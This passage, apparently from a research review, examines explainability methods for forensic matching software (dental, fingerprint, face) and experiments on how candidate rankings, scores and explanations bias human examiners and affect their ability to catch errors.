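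The participants also placed their own landmarks, so the same algorithm gave each of them a slightly different overlay. Their placements of the landmark at the top of the skull differed by 7.4 mm on average. Some of the researchers in this study and in the dental one work for Panacea, which makes the software used in both.

A program can also compare X-rays point by point instead of by their outlines. Heinrich, Güttler and colleagues (2020), in *Automatic human identification based on dental X-ray radiographs using computer vision*, searched 61,545 panoramic X-rays for 43 people, three of them dead. Their program finds small distinctive patterns in two images, such as the edge of a filling, and counts how many match. Two X-rays of the same person had 52 matching points on average, and those of different people had four. The program can mark each matching point on both images, so an expert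 can check whether it lies on the same filling.

Heinrich and colleagues report that they identified all 43 people, but their preferred settings failed for one living person and two of the dead, so they used other settings for those three. In a real case the person's identity is unknown, so nobody can tell which settings give the right answer. One group of settings ranked the right person first for all 43, but for six of them the program found no more shared points than it sometimes found between different people.

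### Networks that read and rules that compare

In *Can deep learning identify humans by automatically constructing a database*, a neural network reads codes from X-rays and a simple rule compares them, with a penalty of 10 points for a change that should be impossible. An odontologist can check this comparison like any other, but also has to check whether the network read the teeth correctly.

For each of 1,029 people, the program ranked all 1,029 people's older X-rays. The person's own older X-ray was in the first 5% of the list, or about 51 records, in 59.4% of cases, and in the first 20% in 83.2%. The study does not separate the network's reading errors from real changes in the teeth, but those errors were common. In a separate test, the network found 99.6% of the natural teeth but only 84.3% of the fillings and other restorations. Even specialists find it difficult to distinguish tooth-coloured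 fillings from sound teeth.

If the network misses a filling in the older X-ray, the tooth seems to have been sound and filled later, which is explainable. If it misses a filling in the newer X-ray, a filled tooth seems to have become sound, and the right person gets the 10-point penalty.

Suppose a person has the same six restored teeth in both X-rays, the network misses each restoration with probability 15.7%, and the errors are independent. The chance of at least one false conflict of this kind is then 1 − (1 − 0.843 × 0.157)⁶, or about 57%. The true figure is probably lower, because a filling that is hard to see in one X-ray is often hard to see in the other. Even so, the software should show each code next to the part of the X-ray it came from, starting with the teeth that received a penalty.

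Many fingerprint systems first extract the *minutiae*, the points where a ridge ends or splits, and then match their positions and directions. To test several networks that extract minutiae, *AFID* (2026) passed their results to two established matching programs. Its own network came only third in agreement with the minutiae experts had marked, but its minutiae worked well for identification. An examiner may therefore disagree with some of the points that put a print at the top of the list of candidates.

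*LEADER* (2026) describes a network with separate maps for the position, direction and type of each minutia, which an examiner could compare with the print. The researchers also found that the network forms an enhanced internal image of the ridges, in which gaps caused by cuts are closed. This helps it read damaged prints, but a minutia in a reconstructed area is weaker evidence than a visible one, so the examiner needs to know which minutiae are in reconstructed areas.

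### Comparing lists of numbers

Most face recognition systems extract no features that a person could name. A network turns each image into a *vector*, a list of several hundred numbers, and has learned to give similar vectors to images of the same person. The program then calculates the cosine similarity of two vectors **a** and **b**:

s = (**a** · **b**) / (|**a**| |**b**|)

For the short vectors (2, 1) and (1, 2), the similarity is (2 + 2)/(√5 × √5), or 0.8. The calculation is as simple as the linear formula for dental charts, but the numbers do not stand for anything like a match or a filling, so knowing that two faces agree in the 37th number doesn't help an examiner.

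The usual way to explain a neural network's match score is a *saliency map*, a coloured overlay that marks the parts of an image that most influenced the score. *Grad-CAM* is one of the best-known methods for making these maps. A late layer of the network divides the image into a coarse grid, often 7 × 7, and has many values for each square. Grad-CAM calculates how much a small change in these values would affect the score, and uses the result to weight them. It then adds up the weighted values for each square, usually sets negative totals to zero, and enlarges the grid to the size of the image.

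*Development and Validation of AI System for Tooth Detection and Diagnosis* uses Grad-CAM maps to show which pixels led a network to a finding such as a root canal treatment. A dentist can easily check this because the finding has a name and the tooth is visible in the X-ray. Maps like these can also reveal that a network uses an unexpected clue. In *Multi-Task Deep Learning for Sex and Age Estimation from Panoramic Radiographs*, the maps for 11- to 15-year-olds showed activity around braces, which indicate age only indirectly. A matching system that relied on braces would have trouble matching X-rays taken before and after their removal.

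However, the enlarged grid can mark the wrong place. Grad-CAM assumes that each square depends only on the pixels underneath it. Zhang and Günther (2026), in *FAME*, tested this by finding which pixels had to change to remove the information from a single square. In a shallow face recognition network, these pixels were mostly underneath the square. In deeper networks, squares at the top of the grid contained information from the middle of the face. A map might therefore mark the forehead when the network had used the nose.

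Other methods avoid the grid by hiding parts of the image and recalculating the score. Suppose two faces have a similarity of 0.60, which stays the same if the program hides either eye alone but falls to 0.45 if it hides both. Hiding one region at a time would suggest that neither eye matters. *SHAP* gives each region its Shapley value. Hiding an eye lowers the score by 0.15 if the other eye is already hidden and by 0 if it is visible, so each eye's value is the average, 0.075. With many regions there are too many combinations to try, so the program estimates these values from a sample. *LIME* also hides combinations of regions, then fits a simple weighted sum to the resulting scores.

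Hiding a region of an image with a black square adds sharp edges that the network may treat as a feature. In *Interpol review of detection of AI-generated image and video deepfakes, 2022-2025*, van Lierop, Najdenkoska and colleagues (2026) therefore consider SHAP and LIME poorly suited to detecting fake images. They also point out that Grad-CAM and similar maps show which areas influenced a result but not why.

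### Regions that count for and against a match

A map with a single colour scale does not show whether a region raised or lowered the similarity. A bright mouth could mean that the two mouths are alike, which a forensic examiner would treat as a point of agreement, or that they are very different, which the examiner would treat as a discrepancy.

In *Found in Translation*, Doh, Mazini Rodrigues and colleagues (2025) distinguish facial regions that count for a match from those that count against it. They hide the same named region, such as the nose, in both images and recalculate the similarity, which falls if the region counted for the match and rises if it counted against it. For example, if the similarity is 0.60, and hiding the eyes lowers it to 0.45 while hiding the mouth raises it to 0.68, the eyes contributed 0.15 and the mouth −0.08. The examiner can then compare the two mouths and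 decide whether a beard or a facial expression explains the difference. But the method hides only regions that matter to the network across many faces, so it can miss a scar in a region that usually matters little.

Zhang and Günther produce separate maps for similar and dissimilar regions without naming them in advance. Their program, FAME, changes the image in 500 small steps. To map similar regions, it lowers the similarity and marks the pixels that changed most. To map dissimilar regions, it raises the similarity instead. When one person wore a scarf over the mouth, the first map marked the eyes and forehead and the second marked the covered mouth, which makes sense. But when one face was in profile, both maps marked the bridge of the nose and the cheek.

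The two maps overlap because the change that lowers the similarity fastest is the exact opposite of the change that raises it fastest, and FAME records only the size of each change, not its direction. The maps are identical after one step and differ only because of the later steps. They show where the score is sensitive to changes, not which parts of the two faces agree.

Two competing methods did worse on the same kinds of images. CorrRISE hides random patches and checks which ones correlate with higher or lower similarity, and its maps of dissimilar regions often marked the background. FGGB, which traces the individual numbers in the vectors back to the image, often marked almost nothing as dissimilar. Zhang and Günther doubt that a map of dissimilar regions always makes sense, because it is hard to determine which parts of two different people's faces should count as the most dissimilar.

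Even a correct map for one candidate does not show why that candidate ranks above another. Suppose hiding the eyes in the unknown person's photograph lowers the similarity to candidate A by 0.15 and to candidate B by 0.13. The eyes would be bright in both maps, but they add only 0.02 to A's lead. A contrastive map would show this difference for each region of the photograph, just as subtracting one candidate's scores from another's did for dental charts.

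### Testing whether a map is faithful

A saliency map can look convincing and still misrepresent which parts of the image the network used. The most common check is the deletion and insertion test, which *Towards Visual Saliency Explanations of Face Verification* (2023) adapted to pairs of faces. The deletion test hides the pixels that the map marks as most important, then the next most important, and measures the network's accuracy each time. If the map is faithful, accuracy falls quickly and the area under the accuracy curve is small. The insertion test starts with an empty image and adds the most important pixels first, so accuracy should rise quickly and a larger area is better.

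*Towards A Comprehensive Visual Saliency Explanation Framework for AI-based Face Recognition Systems* (2024) extends the test to ranked lists. It averages the unknown face's saliency maps over the top candidates, hides the marked pixels and measures how often the right person still ranks near the top. Because it averages the maps, the test can show that they mark useful parts of a face, but not that they explain why one candidate ranks above another.

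Zhang and Günther tested five methods on pairs of frontal and profile faces. With their deepest network, Grad-CAM had an average accuracy of 74.9% in the deletion test, compared with 56.3% for CorrRISE and 55.8% for FAME. Lower is better in this test, and guessing would give 50%. This is good evidence against using plain Grad-CAM for faces, but not for choosing FAME over CorrRISE. They tested only the maps of similar regions, so the results don't cover the maps of dissimilar regions, which an examiner would need to find discrepancies.

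The test has the same weakness as the methods that hide parts of an image. Accuracy may fall because the network has never seen a face with holes, not because the hidden part was important. Another check is to change the network's parameters and see whether the map changes. Zhang and Günther cite earlier work in which some maps did not respond to such changes, so those maps cannot have explained what the network had learned.

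### Scores made from patches

A designer can build a similarity score from parts that an examiner can see, instead of explaining the score afterwards. Ozturk, Bhatta and colleagues (2025), in *Restricted Receptive Fields for Face Verification*, cut each face into 33 overlapping patches, and their network turns each patch into a vector separately. The vector for the face is the average of the patch vectors, so the similarity of two faces is, apart from a scaling factor, a sum over all 33 × 33 = 1,089 pairs of patches. This resembles adding up points for individual teeth in a dental comparison.

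Removing the view of the whole face barely reduced accuracy. Over seven sets of test images, the network was right in 95.07% of cases, compared with 95.09% for a standard network trained in the same way. A version with five larger patches reached 95.69%.

The patch method also did well in deletion and insertion tests, which here measured similarity instead of accuracy. The table gives the results for one set of photographs. The xSSAB and xFace methods explain the standard network after the fact.

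| Source of the map | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) | Seconds per pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random map | 0.658 | 0.658 | 0.11 |
| xSSAB | 0.660 | 0.481 | 0.52 |
| xFace | 0.787 | 0.282 | 61 |
| 33 patches | 0.822 | 0.199 | 0.29 |

The two tests can disagree about the same method. The xSSAB maps were clearly better than random ones in the deletion test but no better in the insertion test. xFace also did no better than chance for some pairs, which the averages don't show. Part of the patch method's advantage may come from its network, which could react differently to hidden areas than the standard network does.

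Summing over patches still does not compare eye with eye and nose with nose, because a patch in one face often most resembles a different part of the other. When both photographs of a person were frontal, the most similar patch was in the same place less than half the time. When one face was in profile, this fell to about 20%. An examiner who sees a bright patch over the left eye therefore also needs to see which parts of the other face it resembled.

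Ozturk and colleagues also tried a version that compares only patches in the same position, which is much easier to check. With small patches its accuracy was 93.12%, about two points below the standard network, but with larger ones it was 95.18%. The version with larger patches was up to 0.8 points less accurate than the standard network on photographs from different angles, but about two points more accurate on frontal photographs in which beards and moustaches had changed. It might therefore be the better choice for forensic work with two frontal photographs. An examiner still can't see how the network calculates the similarity of two patches, but can look at both and judge whether they are alike.

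### Explanations in words

*AlignFace* (Huang, Zhang and Lim, 2026) breaks the similarity of two faces down into named features, such as lip colour and the distance between the pupils. This breakdown is close to what an examiner would write in a report. However, the method predicts how similar two faces look to people, so it may rate two brothers as very similar.

Models that process both images and text can write the explanation themselves. In *Vision Language Model Fusion for Explainable Face Recognition*, Estrada-Real, Alapatt and colleagues (2026) gave four such models 200,000 pairs of faces and asked for a similarity score and a justification for each pair. They then passed two models' answers to another model, which made the final decision. According to their abstract, combining scores, texts and images in this way was more accurate than specialised face recognition models.

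The better accuracy does not make the justifications faithful. The researchers advised the models to look at features such as the eyes, nose and jaw, so a justification that mentions the nose may reflect the instructions more than the comparison. Estrada-Real and colleagues also cite a study in which models referred to facial features that nobody could verify in the images. An examiner can check whether a described feature is in the image, but not whether it affected the score.

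An accurate description can also be poor evidence. An example in *VerLM* (2026), which trained a model to explain face comparisons, lists an oval face, almond-shaped brown eyes, a straight nose and fair skin as matching features. It then describes a small mole that appears in only one image as insignificant next to the overall similarity. A face examiner would probably look at the mole first, because millions of people share the other features.

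## How a candidate's position and score sway the examiner

Examiners usually see which candidate is ranked first, and often a score, before they read any explanation. If this changes how they judge the evidence, their conclusion is no longer an independent check on the ranking. Researchers have tested the effect with fingerprints and faces, but none of the experiments below used teeth.

### Moving the true fingerprint up and down the list

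The best evidence from working examiners comes from *Quantified Assessment of AFIS Contextual Information on Accuracy and Reliability* (Dror and Wertheim, 2011), which also led to a 2012 journal article. Dror and Wertheim sent fingerprint searches to 23 examiners, who believed they were ordinary casework. Each examiner received 160 marks of low or medium quality, half with a list of 10 candidates and half with a list of 20, for a total of 3,680 lists and 55,200 comparisons across all examiners. The examiners had to judge every candidate on a list, even after finding a match.

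About half the lists contained the true print, in one of four positions. Different examiners received the same mark with the true print in different positions, so the difficulty of the print could not explain a difference between positions. A miss in this table means the examiner excluded the true print or called it inconclusive.

| Position of the true print | Missed |
|---|---|
| First | 26.2% |
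| High (2nd of 10 or 3rd of 20) | 28.3% |
| Low (8th of 10 or 15th of 20) | 31.3% |
| Last | 26.3% |

These differences could easily be due to chance (p = 0.336), and examiners did as well with the last position as with the first. But with only about 460 true prints in each position, the experiment could have missed a real difference of three or four percentage points.

Position did affect how long examiners looked. They spent significantly more time on the true print when it came first, and quick comparisons had more misses. Dror and Wertheim therefore fitted a formula that predicts the chance of a miss from position and time together. They don't give the unit of time, but if it is seconds and the logarithm is the natural one, the formula gives these figures:

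| Time on the true print | Missed if first | Missed if lower |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 42% | 55% |
| 60 seconds | 34% | 39% |
| 300 seconds | 24% | 20% |

Dror and Wertheim conclude that position matters most when examiners are quick, but their result may have another explanation. Examiners chose how long to spend, and they usually took their time over the first candidate. The few first candidates they finished quickly may have been the obvious matches, which would lower the miss rate for quick comparisons without any bias in judgement.

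False identifications were rare, with 49 in all 55,200 comparisons. Dror and Wertheim show their positions only in graphs, but the fitted curves allow a reader to calculate the rates:

| Position of the candidate | False identifications, lists of 10 | False identifications, lists of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.64% | 0.37% |
| 2 | 0.42% | 0.21% |
| 5 | 0.11% | 0.04% |
| 10 | 0.01% | 0.003% |

An examiner was about 50 times as likely to identify the wrong person in first place as in tenth place on a list of 10. The position may not have caused the errors, because the software puts the most similar prints at the top. Dror and Wertheim reply that some of these errors occurred while the true print was further down the same list. But the examiners judged each candidate separately, so they could have mistaken a very similar print at the top for a match whatever came later. Also, all but 12 of the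 49 errors were on lists where the examiner had reported more than one identification, perhaps by clicking the wrong button.

### Do the scores matter less than the order?

Dror and Wertheim report in their abstract that the position of the true print affected examiners but its score did not. In their second experiment, moving the displayed scores further apart had no significant effect on misses (p = 0.186). In the third, they varied both scores and positions, and neither had a significant effect on misses by itself. This time, however, examiners spent longer on candidates with higher scores, and the position of the true print made no significant difference to the time. The score may therefore also direct an examiner's attention.

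Stewart and Kukucka (2025), in *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, cite the fingerprint work as showing that examiners more often declared a match with the first print listed, whether or not it actually matched. The 2011 data do not support this for true matches, which examiners recognised about equally often whether they were listed first or last.

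Their own experiment tested how scores affect judgments of faces. They showed 149 members of the public a photograph of a robber alongside three candidates, none of whom was the robber, and asked them to rate each candidate's resemblance to the robber from 1 to 7. The program had supposedly given the candidates scores of 98, 90 and 84, but the researchers had assigned the scores at random.

| Displayed score | Mean similarity rating | Share of identifications |
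|---|---|---|
| 98 | 4.21 | 34.5% |
| 90 | 3.58 | 31.8% |
| 84 | 3.20 | 33.6% |

Participants rated the candidate with a score of 98 as more similar to the robber, but they were about equally likely to identify any of the three candidates (p = 0.938). Only 110 participants identified anyone, so each candidate's share of the identifications has a margin of error of about nine percentage points, and the study could have missed a moderate effect.

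The candidate with a score of 98 also always came first and the one with 84 always last, so it is impossible to tell whether the score or the order changed the ratings. Participants also paid little attention. Only 21 of the 149 made fewer than two mistakes in a check with six statements about the candidates, and the researchers kept everyone in the analysis. They argue that inattention usually weakens such effects, which makes the result for ratings more convincing but the lack of an effect on identifications less convincing.

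In a second task, the candidates came with a short biography instead of a score. Participants who identified somebody chose the man with similar past convictions 51.2% of the time, compared with 26.2% for a man who had been in prison during the crime and 22.6% for one who had served in the military. This suggests that a biography is more persuasive than a score, but the two tasks are not strictly comparable because the faces in this one were Black and those in the other were White. In disaster work, a note that a candidate was staying at the hotel where searchers found the body might have a similar effect. Unlike a criminal record, the note is real evidence of identity, but it doesn't show whether the teeth match.

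*Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*, from the Federation of American Scientists, counts at least nine documented wrongful arrests linked to face recognition in the United States by March 2026.

### A label changes the threshold

Some programs give a verdict as well as a score. Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, asked 376 volunteers to judge 12 pairs of faces and analysed the answers of 343. One group saw only the faces. The others also saw a label, "same person" or "different people", which supposedly came from a computer or another person and was wrong half the time.

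| Label | Same-person pairs judged the same | Different-person pairs judged the same |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 19% |
| "Same person" | 72% | 25% |
| "Different people" | 66% | 17% |

A label could have this effect in two ways. It might distract people from the faces, so that they see fewer differences, or it might change how much similarity they require before they say "same". *Signal detection theory* separates the two. Let H be the share of same-person pairs that people judge to be the same, F the share of different-person pairs they judge to be the same, and z the function that turns a share into a position on the standard normal curve. Then

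sensitivity d′ = z(H) − z(F)

criterion c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

A higher d′ means people are better at telling the two kinds of pairs apart, and a lower c means they say "same" more readily. With the label "same person", z(0.72) is 0.58 and z(0.25) is −0.67, so d′ is about 1.25 and c about 0.05. With "different people", d′ is about 1.37 and c about 0.27. Howard and colleagues found that the difference in sensitivity (d′) was within the margin of error, while the criterion (c) clearly moved. People needed less similarity to accept a match when the label was "same person".

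A lower threshold makes each acceptance weaker evidence. When the label was "different people", volunteers judged true matches to be the same person 3.9 times (66/17) as often as non-matches. When the label was "same person", the ratio was only 2.9 (72/25). *Science, evidence, law, and justice* describes a model by Bill Thompson in which irrelevant information that lowers an examiner's threshold markedly increases the risk of convicting an innocent person. A good ranking is certainly relevant, and some examiners object that context makes decisions more accurate. But the software computed the ranking from the same records the examiner is looking at, so an examiner who becomes more confident because of the score, and then reports their opinion as separate support for it, counts the same dental evidence twice.

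The labels had almost the same effect whether they came from a computer or a person, although more volunteers distrusted other people's ability to identify faces (18%) than a computer's (8%). If this also holds for experts, the second odontologist must see neither the software's ranking nor the first odontologist's conclusion.

### Why people with a good system do worse than the system alone

In *Simulated Automated Facial Recognition Systems as Decision-Aids in Forensic Face Matching Tasks* (Carragher and Hancock, 2022), participants first judged 84 pairs of faces alone and then another 84 with help from a simulated system. They knew that the system was right 97.6% of the time and that they should correct its errors.

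| | Correct |
|---|---|
| People alone | 75.5% |
| People who saw the system's verdict | 83.5% |
| System alone | 97.6% |

The system helped, but people using it still made about 14 errors in 84 pairs, while the system alone made two. At most two of the 14 errors can have come from accepting one of its wrong verdicts. In the other 12 or more, people overruled a correct verdict.

Automation bias is therefore only part of the problem, because participants followed the system too much when it was wrong, as their lower accuracy on those pairs shows, and too little when it was right. To do better than the system, a reviewer who caught both of its errors could overrule only one of its 82 correct verdicts. In another experiment, Carragher and Hancock put the system's errors only on pairs that people found easy (human accuracy above 89%), and participants still often failed to correct them.

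The real face recognition program behind this simulation had made no errors on these faces, so the researchers had to add some. In *Automated face recognition assists with low-prevalence face identity mismatches*, Mueller, Hancock and colleagues (2024) used the actual output of another program, which was right on all 160 of their pairs. They told participants that it had been more than 99.9% accurate on similar tests. Even so, none of the 110 participants got every answer right with its help. Participants who said they trusted AI more did not follow the program more closely.

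These participants were members of the public, but White, Dunn and colleagues (2015) tested passport staff in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*. The staff examined lists of eight faces that a commercial program had selected from over a million passport photographs. Half the lists contained the right person, and the staff had 18 seconds for each list.

| Group | Correct |
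|---|---|
| 7 specialist facial examiners | 69.1% |
| 24 passport officers who check such lists in their daily work | 48.1% |
| 48 untrained people | 47.6% |

Years of experience made no difference within either professional group. The specialists chose a wrong face less often than the others but missed the right one just as often. More recent work with professionals has focused on accuracy rather than the effect of a ranking. For example, Noyes (2025), in *A Forensic Facial Examiner and Professional Team Advantage*, tested 61 examiners and 39 professional teams on masked faces.

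Poor images make human review even less reliable, and the reviewers may not notice. In *Peepers & Pixels* (2025), people shown faces with only five pixels between the eyes were right 35.9% of the time, but their confidence was still 70.7%.

These experiments show that adding a human reviewer does not automatically make a system safer, but they do not justify an identification board letting the software decide. The face-matching systems gave a verdict on each pair, and in these experiments the verdict was almost always right. A dental ranking only orders the candidates, so somebody comes first even when the right person is not on the list, and the odontologist has to judge whether any candidate is a match. An operation can find out whether its reviewers help by recording how often they overrule the software and how often they are right when they do.

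People and systems can also work together without the person seeing the system's answer first. The University of New South Wales paper *Combining the facial recognition decisions of humans and computers* (2018) reports that combining one examiner's responses with those of the best algorithm gave perfect accuracy on the researchers' test. Carragher and Hancock point out that this method treats the two judgements as separate events, so neither influences the other. It might suit an operation that wants a numerical check, but averaging two opinions does not give the odontologist any dental reasons to cite in a signed conclusion.

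### What each safeguard costs

Stewart and Kukucka support a proposal from fingerprint examiners to remove the scores and put the candidates in random order. Dror and Wertheim came close to testing this proposal when they reordered some of their lists. In their second experiment, the odds of missing the true print were about 1.5 times as high on reordered lists, and examiners also made more false identifications on reordered lists of 10. In the third experiment, reordering had no significant effect on misses. However, nobody had told the examiners that the order was random, so they may have relied on a meaningless ranking. Examiners who know that the list is shuffled might behave differently. Dror and Wertheim considered it "far from clear" that shuffling was warranted.

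White and colleagues also showed the candidates in random order without scores, and most participants still got about half the lists wrong. Shuffling can remove a bias towards the first candidate, but it doesn't make similar faces easier to tell apart.

The main drawback of shuffling the candidates is that the examiner takes longer to reach the true record. In the dental test with 42 candidates, the reordered criteria put the true record at position 2.14 on average, while a random order would put it at 21.5. With the 2,464 antemortem records from the World Trade Center, a random order would put it at about 1,230 on average. An operation can therefore shuffle only a shortlist. If the examiner has to compare everyone on the shortlist anyway, as in the fingerprint experiment, shuffling it adds no comparisons.

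Shuffling the candidates also conflicts with contrastive explanations, because explaining why A ranks above B reveals their order. The software would have to withhold that explanation until the examiner had recorded a conclusion.

Hiding the scores stops a high number from swaying the examiner, but it also hides how uncertain the system is. Mueller and colleagues gave one group the program's similarity score and another only its verdict, "match" or "mismatch". The groups were equally good at telling matches from mismatches. The group with scores changed its confidence less when the score was close to the program's threshold, while the other group treated every verdict alike and was more inclined to say "match". That inclination is dangerous when mismatches are rare, and here they made up 10% of pairs.

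The verdicts may not have caused this inclination to say "match", since a separate group that never saw the program's answers was about as ready to say it as the group that saw only verdicts. The scores seem to have made people more cautious, which is a reason to show them at some point. Showing a "match" verdict while hiding its score is probably the worst combination.

Stewart and Kukucka suggest a compromise in which the examiner records a decision before seeing the score and may change the decision afterwards, with any change also recorded. This lets a reviewer see when the score changed the examiner's decision, though it doesn't prevent bias.

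**Shortening the list.** *Humans and algorithms for facial recognition* (Heyer, Semmler and Hendrickson, 2018) found that even experienced reviewers made more false alarms and fewer correct identifications with lists of 100 faces than with shorter lists. They were also slower and less confident. Cutting a list from 20 candidates to 10 may matter less. Dror and Wertheim found no difference in misses between the two lengths, although examiners spent more time on the true print in the shorter lists.

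A shorter list omits some true candidates. White and colleagues cite a test in which the program they used placed the right person among its first eight faces in about 90% of searches of 1.6 million police photographs. In the other 10% or so, an examiner shown only those eight faces would not see the right person. In the dental test, a list of six included about 95% of the true records under the reordered criteria, but fewer under Adams and Aschheim's order. The length of the list should therefore depend on how well the ranking performs in tests, and the examiner should know how often the right person is left off.

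**Recording features before seeing candidates.** An examiner who writes down what the unknown record shows before seeing any candidates cannot unconsciously adjust that description to suit the first one. Disaster teams already do much of this, since two odontologists chart the body before anyone compares it with a missing person. They could do the same for X-rays by noting the outlines of fillings and the shapes of roots before opening the candidate list.

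None of these experiments tested this directly. The closest evidence comes from an experiment in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, in which participants predicted whether defendants would reoffend, then saw a program's prediction and could change their own. They changed it in only a minority of cases. Predicting first may have made them more likely to keep their own answer, but they also knew that the program was wrong 32% of the time, which was a good reason to ignore it.

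Judging first may not protect people for long. Mueller and colleagues' participants rated every pair of faces before they saw the program's answer for it, but in the group shown only verdicts, these first ratings shifted towards "match" within the first 40 pairs. People seem to have learned from earlier answers what to expect. An odontologist who has just confirmed ten first-ranked candidates in a row could develop a similar habit.

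Recording features before seeing a candidate takes time for every body, including those with no plausible candidate. The notes also can't be final. In the earlier example of eight teeth, the odontologist notices only during the comparison that the dentist may have recorded a filling one tooth too far back. Examiners must be able to return to the X-ray and correct their notes, but they should mark what they added after seeing a candidate.

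**Adding candidates known to be wrong.** Stewart and Kukucka also propose including a few faces that cannot be the right person, such as people who died before the crime. If an examiner picks one, the team can tell that it was an error, which is usually impossible in real casework. A dental team could add the records of consenting living patients. Each added record means another comparison, and the team would need to make sure that nobody mistakes it for a missing person's record.

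## Whether explanations help experts catch errors

Explanations give examiners more information, whereas hiding scores and shuffling candidates withhold it. The assumption is that an expert who sees why the software ranked the wrong person first is more likely to reject that person. Trials with doctors have mostly failed to show this benefit. Results have been more encouraging when people could quickly check the explanation against the evidence, which is a reason to expect a list of teeth to help more than a heat map.

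### Four outcomes behind one average

*Appropriate reliance* means following the system when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. A ranking is right if its first candidate is the correct person.

| | Expert follows the system | Expert overrides the system |
|---|---|---|
| System right | Correct identification | Under-reliance: the right person rejected |
| System wrong | Over-reliance: the wrong person accepted | Error caught |

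An examiner who rejects the right person delays the identification, though a second examiner or a new X-ray may still correct the error. But if the examiner accepts the wrong person, a family can receive a stranger's remains.

Average accuracy adds the two together. Suppose that the software puts the right person first in 90 of 100 cases, that an odontologist who rejects a wrong candidate then reaches the correct conclusion, and that adding explanations has this effect:

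| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right candidates accepted, of 90 | 81 | 84 |
| Wrong candidates rejected, of 10 | 6 | 3 |
| Correct decisions, of 100 | 87 | 87 |
| Wrong identifications | 4 | 7 |

Accuracy stays at 87%, but the number of wrong identifications rises from 4 to 7. The better the system, the easier it is to miss such a change, because the few cases it gets wrong hardly affect the average.

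In two experiments, people accepted more of an AI's wrong recommendations when they were given explanations. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) tested explanations that give the expected result of each choice. Accuracy was almost the same in all three conditions, at 65.5% to 66.9%, but participants who saw the expected results overrode only 29.1% of the wrong recommendations, a smaller share than in the other two conditions. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), people followed an AI's predictions more often when a language model explained them. Much of the increase came from following wrong predictions, and average accuracy hardly changed.

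A trial can also miss the problem if it includes no wrong advice. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports that explanations improved accuracy, but its trial included only cases in which the advice was correct. In such a trial, anything that persuades people to follow the advice will raise their accuracy.

### Hardly any tests with forensic examiners

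No published experiment appears to have measured whether explanations help forensic examiners reject wrong candidates. The small study of DNA experts by Veldhuis and colleagues measured trust and preferences instead. *Optimizing Face-matching with Artificial Intelligence (AI) through Trust Calibration* (Ng, 2024) found that professional face matchers, like novices, did worse when the AI's advice was wrong. In a separate experiment, Ng showed dissimilarity scores next to wrong verdicts, and the scores had no effect on decisions. Because a score does not give the reasons for a verdict, this result does not tell us how the professionals would have used an explanation.

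*Evaluating the Impact of AI-Generated Visual Explanations on Decision-Making for Image Matching* (Wazzan, Wright and colleagues, 2025) covers the task closest to a search for a missing person. Participants used TraffickCam, a search engine that helps human trafficking investigators identify the hotel room in a photograph. It ranks hotel images by similarity to the photograph, and half the participants could open a heat map of the regions that contributed most to each match. Each participant submitted their own ranked list of hotels, which scored 1 if the right hotel came first, 1/2 if second, and so on. On the hard searches, the average score was 0.69 with heat maps and 0.63 without, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

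The study recruited 54 people on a college campus and analysed 45, so it could have missed a moderate effect. It also excluded seven people who never opened a heat map, which may have left a more careful group in the heat-map condition. Several participants wrote that they used the map to confirm a match they had already noticed. People who use an explanation only for confirmation are unlikely to find errors with it.

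In *Do explanations expose bias?*, Rodrigues, Ehinger and colleagues (2025) asked 40 people to compare saliency maps from fair and biased face recognition models. During training, the biased models had seen either light-skinned or dark-skinned faces only from the front. When the biased model had seen dark-skinned faces only from the front, participants favoured the fair model in 52.8% of trials, about as often as they would by guessing. When it had seen light-skinned faces only from the front, they favoured the biased model in 58.1% of trials.

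These participants were not experts, which is common in this field. Of the 79 studies that Peixoto and colleagues reviewed, 33 tested explanations on lay people, 29 on experts and 17 on both. Most of the useful evidence about experts comes from medicine.

### Doctors who received wrong advice

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) reports a randomised trial with 457 hospital clinicians in 13 US states. The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. Each saw some predictions from a standard model and some from a deliberately biased one. About half also saw image-based explanations. Without AI, the clinicians' accuracy was 73.0%.

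| What clinicians saw | Change in accuracy, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 |
| Standard model with explanations | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 |
| Biased model with explanations | −9.1 |

Explanations recovered 2.3 points of the loss caused by the biased model (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). The trial therefore does not rule out a modest benefit, but even a 7.2-point benefit would leave more than a third of the loss unrecovered.

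The type of explanation can matter more when the advice is right than when it is wrong. In another randomised experiment, 220 US physicians, 132 of them radiologists, received advice on eight chest X-rays. The advice was wrong for two of the X-rays. One group saw a box around the suspicious area, and the other saw a typical X-ray of the suggested disease for comparison.

| Explanation | Accuracy when the advice was right | Accuracy when the advice was wrong |
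|---|---|---|
| Box around the suspicious area | 92.8% | 23.6% |
| Typical X-ray for comparison | 85.3% | 26.1% |

Over all eight cases, physicians shown boxes were about five points more accurate, entirely because they did better when the advice was correct. They also accepted advice more quickly, whether it was right or wrong. The experiment had no group without explanations, so the explanations may have had little to do with the low accuracy on wrong advice. Still, neither kind of explanation was enough to protect most physicians from an error.

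A systematic review from May 2026, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, rated only eight of its studies (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias. In one of these eight, 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. They were 82.5% accurate alone, 87.7% accurate with an AI prediction, and 88.5% accurate when they also saw a saliency map. The gain from adding the saliency map was not statistically significant.

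The strongest recent claim in favour of explanations comes from *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases each. A control group worked alone, and three groups received advice from the language model GPT-4 in different formats. Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than the control group and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw only a diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists find and correct the model's errors.

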